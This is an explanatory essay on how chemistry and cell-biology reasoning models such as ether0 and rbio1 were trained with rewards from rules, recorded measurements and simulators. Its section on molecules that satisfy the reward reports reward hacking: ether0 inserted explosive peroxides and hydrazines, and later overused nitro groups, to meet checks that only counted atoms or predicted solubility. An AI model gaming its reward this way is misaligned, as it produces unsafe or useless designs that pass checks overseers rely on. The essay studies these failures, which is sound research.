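An archive can score any forecast of a recorded event, because the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A student that designs molecules may propose one that nobody has ever made. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, handled this by combining records with rules and predictors. They work at FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, and their 24-billion-parameter student, ether0, practised on about 640,000 problems whose answers are molecules or reactions written as text. Its rewards came from three sources:

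- **Rules.** If the problem asks for a molecule with a certain formula, a program counts the atoms.
- **Recorded measurements.** If the problem asks what a known reaction produces, a program compares the answer with the recorded product. For properties such as scent and toxicity, the student chooses among molecules that somebody has already tested.
- **Predictors.** One estimates how well a redesigned molecule dissolves in water. Another, the Molecular Transformer, predicts whether the ingredients that the student proposes would react to form the target molecule. The student also has to choose ingredients that suppliers sell.

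The reward depended partly on predictors in nearly three in ten problems. Narayanan and colleagues' description of the problems as experimentally grounded is fair for the starting molecules, but the reward for a redesigned molecule still depends on a prediction.

The student's first teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which was right less than 1% of the time on many of the tasks. Narayanan and colleagues kept its wrong answers too, because they wanted the student to learn a way of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. They then trained seven specialist models with GRPO, taught a single model to imitate their correct answers, and trained that model on all the tasks again.

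### Where ether0 did well

On problems with open answers, ether0 was more accurate in every category than general models such as o1 and Claude, other chemistry models, and four people who could use drawing software but no reference works. On multiple-choice questions, which made up less than 3% of its training problems, it scored 50.1%, below o1's 52.2%. When the prompt included one worked example, it scored higher than every frontier model in the comparison.

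This is good evidence that a student can far outperform a weak teacher on tasks with exact rules or recorded answers. The results on solubility are less convincing, because the same kind of predictor both trained the student and scored its test.

ether0 predicted the products of reactions more accurately than the Molecular Transformer, the model that had checked its answers on a different task, choosing ingredients. ether0 was right 70% of the time after 46,000 examples, while the Molecular Transformer was right 64.1% of the time after learning from nearly 480,000 reactions in another collection. This comes close to showing a student that outdid its own checker, but ether0's rewards for predicting products were based on recorded products, not on the Molecular Transformer's judgments. The test reactions also came from the same database as ether0's training reactions, which probably helped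 it.

The result does suggest a problem for the task of choosing ingredients. If the student correctly predicts that a reaction would fail but the Molecular Transformer predicts that it would work, the student still earns a reward for proposing it. A better student can recognize more of the Molecular Transformer's mistakes, so it has more opportunities to earn rewards this way.

### Molecules that satisfy the reward

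The formula C₂H₆O₂ fits both ethylene glycol, the main ingredient in many antifreezes, and dimethyl peroxide, which can explode. A program that only counts atoms accepts either one. In early versions of the training, ether0 learned to insert peroxides, which contain two linked oxygen atoms, whenever a formula required more oxygen. It also added hydrazines, which contain two linked nitrogen atoms, to raise the predicted solubility. Hand-written rules, trained models and a standard score for drug-like molecules all failed to stop this behavior.

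Narayanan and colleagues then collected the rings and small groups of atoms found in known molecules, and rejected any answer that contained one outside this collection. The filter made the answers more plausible, but it also rejected sound molecules with new kinds of rings, so the student got no credit for some of the most original designs.

A molecule built from familiar parts can still make a poor drug. After the change, ether0 used too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but which drug designers prefer to avoid. Narayanan and colleagues removed answers with nitro groups or any of five other unwanted features from some of the imitation data, and gave a bonus for avoiding these features during the last 50 training steps. Each repair dealt with a fault that a chemist had noticed. A molecule that is harmful in a way no rule covers would still earn the full reward.

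### A simulated cell as the checker

Since ether0, researchers have applied similar training to cells. *SynthPert* (2025) trains a model on machine-written explanations of how cells respond to changes in their genes. *PertMind* (2026) uses recorded gene responses as rewards. Its student practised only predicting responses, but it also got better at identifying which gene caused a given response.

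*rbio1*, a 2025 Chan Zuckerberg Initiative paper by Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, tested using a simulator's predictions in place of the recorded responses. A typical question was whether turning down the gene AARS in a line of liver cells would change the activity of the gene ATAD2B. Measurements existed for four cell lines. The simulator, a small neural network, learned from three of them and predicted the answers for the fourth. Those predictions served as rewards for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

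The student's reward was the probability that the simulator gave to its answer. Istrate and colleagues call this soft verification, but it doesn't teach the student to be equally unsure. If the simulator puts the probability of an effect at $p$ and the student answers "yes" with probability $s$, the average reward is

$$s\,p + (1-s)(1-p) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,s.$$

Whenever $p$ is above one half, the student maximizes its expected reward by always answering "yes", even if $p$ is only 0.51. The Brier score would have rewarded it for reporting 51%. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the attempts differ only in their answers, a 51% verdict pushes the student toward "yes" as strongly as a 99% verdict does.

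### Simulated rewards against real ones

The table gives each student's F1 score, which is high only if the student finds most of the real effects and most of the effects it reports are real. The untrained model scored 0.231.

| Source of rewards | All the data | A fifth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Real measurements | 0.750 | 0.578 |
| The simulator | 0.669 | 0.588 |
| A random mixture of both | – | 0.648 |

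With all the data, the student trained with real measurements found 83% of the real effects, and the student trained with the simulator found 81%. The second student also reported an effect in 10% of the cases without one, compared with 6% for the first. With a fifth of the data, the difference between the two was well within the noise.

The comparison on all the data favours real measurements because the student that used them had trained on all four cell lines. Istrate and colleagues also trained students on real measurements from three lines and tested them on the fourth. The simulator's students did about as well as those, which makes sense because the simulator had been trained on the same three lines. The simulator needed no new experiments, but it depended on data from earlier ones, and a developer who has that data can also train a student on it directly.

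The gain from the mixture is the better argument for using a simulator. The order of training can also matter. In another experiment, rewarding students for recalling facts from the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do, helped when it came before training on real measurements but did harm when it came afterwards. An unreliable checker may therefore be most useful early, while the student is still learning the basics.

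Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, which describes a version trained with a larger simulator, acknowledges that soft rewards could produce an inaccurate model. In response, the model's developers showed that the student beat ordinary language models, but a student can do that even if it has learned all of its simulator's mistakes.

### Whether a student can outdo its predictor

A student trained using a predictor can outperform its teacher fairly easily if the predictor incorporates measurements that the teacher never learned from. To outperform the predictor too, the student has to be right where the predictor is wrong, even though its reward favours agreeing with the predictor.

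Random mistakes needn't prevent that, but the student will tend to learn systematic ones, as in the arithmetic experiments. The student may also have an advantage, because it has probably been trained on a lot of biology text that a small neural network hasn't.

Neither project proves that a student can exceed both its teacher and its predictor, though the claim is plausible. Istrate and colleagues' main results don't include the simulator's own score, and ether0 beat the Molecular Transformer on a task where its rewards came from real reactions rather than predictions.

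More tests against the predictor wouldn't help, because the student would lose a point each time it corrected one of the predictor's mistakes.

New experiments would help, and they need only cover the questions where the student and its predictor disagree. If the two agree on 900 of 1,000 new yes-or-no questions, those 900 can't show which is better. On each of the other 100, either the student or the predictor is right. If careful, repeated measurements favour the student on 65 of them, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the student's overall accuracy is 3 percentage points higher than the predictor's. The developer would then have to run the same test on the questions where the student and its teacher disagree. Using a cell line that none of the three had learned from would make the test harder and more informative.

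Molecules need a different test, because a predictor can score designs but can't propose them. A laboratory could make equal numbers of molecules designed by the student, its teacher and a simple search program that picks whatever the predictor scores highest. To pass, the student would have to design more molecules that work than either of the others when chemists measure them, including their stability and the other properties that its reward left out.

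For forecasts, the equivalent is a set of questions that are still open when the student answers. Mantic's system beat the Metaculus community's combined forecast in a live tournament in autumn 2025, but it then ran on models that had no special training in forecasting. A trained student would have to pass the same kind of test against its teacher. The developer would have to wait months for the outcomes only once, rather than at every training step.
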